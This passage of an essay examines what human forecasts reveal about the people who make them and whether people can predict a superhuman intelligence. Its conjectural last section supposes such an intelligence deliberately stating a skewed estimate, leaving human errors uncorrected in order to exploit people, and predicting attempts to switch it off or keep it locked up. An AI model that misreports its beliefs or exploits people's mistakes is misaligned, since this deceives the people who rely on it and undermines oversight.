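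The 2022 forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply slow to expect change. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A mind correcting human forecasts of technology would therefore need to know which technology they were about. It also couldn't take much reassurance from agreement between people and today's AI forecasters, since both may make the same mistake.

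### What a wrong forecast reveals about its holder

During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-long forecasts contained no information about the weather. When he warned his superiors, they told him that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". The forecasts would still have helped anyone who wanted to predict the general's plans.

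People act on what they expect, so their expectations are evidence about what they will do. A shipping company that expects trade to double will order more ships. If a superhuman intelligence knows trade won't grow, it can predict both the order and the company's later losses. A voter who is sure her candidate will win may stay at home. Gardner and Tetlock note that in Cairo in 2011, people deciding whether to join a protest had to guess how many others would come, because a small crowd was much more dangerous than a large one. An observer needed to know those guesses, whether or not they were right, to predict the size of the crowd.

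Wrong forecasts can be more useful than right ones for predicting a war. Suppose two countries claim territory worth 100, a war would cost each country 15, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects to gain 70 − 15 = 55 by fighting, and no division of the territory gives both of them 55. If they agreed that one had a 70% chance and the other 30%, fighting would be worth 55 to the stronger country and 15 to the weaker, so they could find a division that both preferred to war.

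The two forecasts of 70% can't both be right. But an observer who knew that the two governments believed them would have reason to expect a war, while one who knew only that the true chance was 50% would not. This assumes that the governments act on their forecasts and can't persuade each other.

Forecasts about the distant future can also reveal what theory the forecaster holds, whether or not they turn out to be accurate. Among the 34 forecasters of 1997, those who thought nuclear deterrence was robust gave a much lower chance of nuclear weapons being used within a century (a correlation of −0.77). Their views on deterrence were unrelated to their forecasts of which countries would get the weapons.

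*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* compares the long-range answers in such tournaments to opinion polls. The comparison fits the 2022 tournament quite well, where accuracy on the questions with known answers had no clear relationship to people's views on the risk of human extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters discussed these risks for four months and neither side materially changed the other's mind. An intelligence that heard one of these forecasts could therefore expect the forecaster to still believe it after a long argument. But the nuclear forecasts show that some long-range answers also contain information about the world.

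People don't always believe the forecasts they give. A commentator may sound certain because audiences like certainty, in which case the forecast is better evidence of what the audience wants to hear than of what will happen. Someone who gives a 20% chance of economic collapse but keeps all her savings in shares probably doesn't mean it, or hasn't thought about what it implies. An intelligence could predict her behaviour better by looking at her savings as well as her forecast.

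### Can people predict a mind smarter than their own?

People also make forecasts about superhuman intelligence itself. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to predicting a chess game against the program Stockfish. A person can be almost certain that Stockfish will win, but she can't predict its moves, because anyone who always could would play at least as well as it does.

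Although the moves determine the result of the game, she can be sure of the result without predicting them, because many different games end with Stockfish winning and she expects it to find one of them. If Stockfish makes a move that looks terrible, she should usually conclude that she has misunderstood the position.

The comparison depends on knowing what the program is trying to do. The rules of chess define the goal, but we may not know what a superhuman intelligence wants, and then we learn very little from a forecast that it will get what it wants. Chess also involves no chance. In backgammon, a much better player can lose a game because of the dice, and a superhuman intelligence could similarly fail if its plan depended on next month's weather.

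Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that people can't accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He argues that anyone who could predict them could also make them, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

At most, this rules out predicting every decision. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will take back a captured queen, because any other move would lose. If she could predict 90% of the grandmaster's moves, and her errors were independent, she would have only a 1.5% chance of predicting every move in a 40-move game. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance, and defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently".

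Being able to predict an AI system's decisions also doesn't prove that a person is as smart as the system. She could run a copy of it on another computer, give it the same inputs, and see what the original was about to do without understanding why. This would stop working once the original had learned something the copy hadn't, or if the copy ran too slowly. The proof is therefore more convincing for people working without such help.

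Yampolskiy also collects arguments that some facts about a superintelligence are predictable. Contributors to Arbital argue that even a very smart agent probably couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because chemists know the relevant rules so well. They add that people who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His prediction seems less secure than the others because it assumes that the superintelligence would want to spread.

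Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found that some computationally irreducible processes are predictable on a large scale, even though there is no shortcut to predicting their details. The same could be true of a superhuman intelligence's plans. Whether a large-scale forecast is good enough depends on its use. Predicting nine in ten of the intelligence's decisions might be enough for an investor to do very well, but it might not be enough for a guard trying to keep it locked up.

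A superhuman intelligence might find it hard to improve on some human forecasts. If a person about to play chess against it predicts that it will almost certainly win, it can hardly make a better forecast, even though it understands the game far better than she does. It would have a large advantage in forecasting if people had misunderstood its goals, since it might know them directly. Even then, it could use their mistaken forecasts to predict whether they would cooperate or try to switch it off.

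### How it might treat human forecasts

This section is conjecture. A superhuman intelligence's attitude to human forecasts would depend on what it wanted as well as what it knew, and being good at forecasting doesn't determine what it would want.

A much smarter mind might reasonably ignore human forecasts if it already had all the information behind them and didn't need to predict the people who made them, as with amateur forecasts of a comet's orbit. It might also ignore forecasts that people had largely copied from an AI system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately, which could make their errors more alike. If a thousand people repeat the same 60% forecast from an AI assistant, they supply little more information than one person would.

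An intelligence that wanted to correct human forecasts would have to know which way they were wrong. Researchers already ask AI models to try this. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes instructing a model to make an estimate, predict whether human forecasts are too high or too low, and move its estimate in the opposite direction. The aim is for the errors to cancel when someone combines the two forecasts. If the right answer is 50 and people estimate 60, a model estimate of 40 makes the average correct.

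But a superhuman intelligence that believed 50 and said 40 would mislead anyone who took its answer at face value. If it cared about being honest with people and expected them to listen, it could say 50 and explain why. It would also have to expect that they wouldn't simply average its answer with their own 60, because that would leave them at 55.

If a superhuman intelligence wanted to know what people would do, it would have a reason to collect even their worst forecasts. Knowing that a government adviser wrongly expects a short war, for example, could help it prevent the war or profit from it. It would often tell the adviser about the mistake if it wanted to help, but it might leave the mistake uncorrected in order to exploit people, since predictable errors make them easier to exploit.

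It might also respect people who forecast well with what they have. Gardner and Tetlock count weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated professionals that researchers have studied. Such people are convenient to consult because an intelligence can take their 70% at face value without working out how much they exaggerate. This practical reason for respect would apply only while people knew something the intelligence didn't. It would learn nothing from the forecast of the woman on the quay, so it would respect her only if it valued good reasoning for its own sake.
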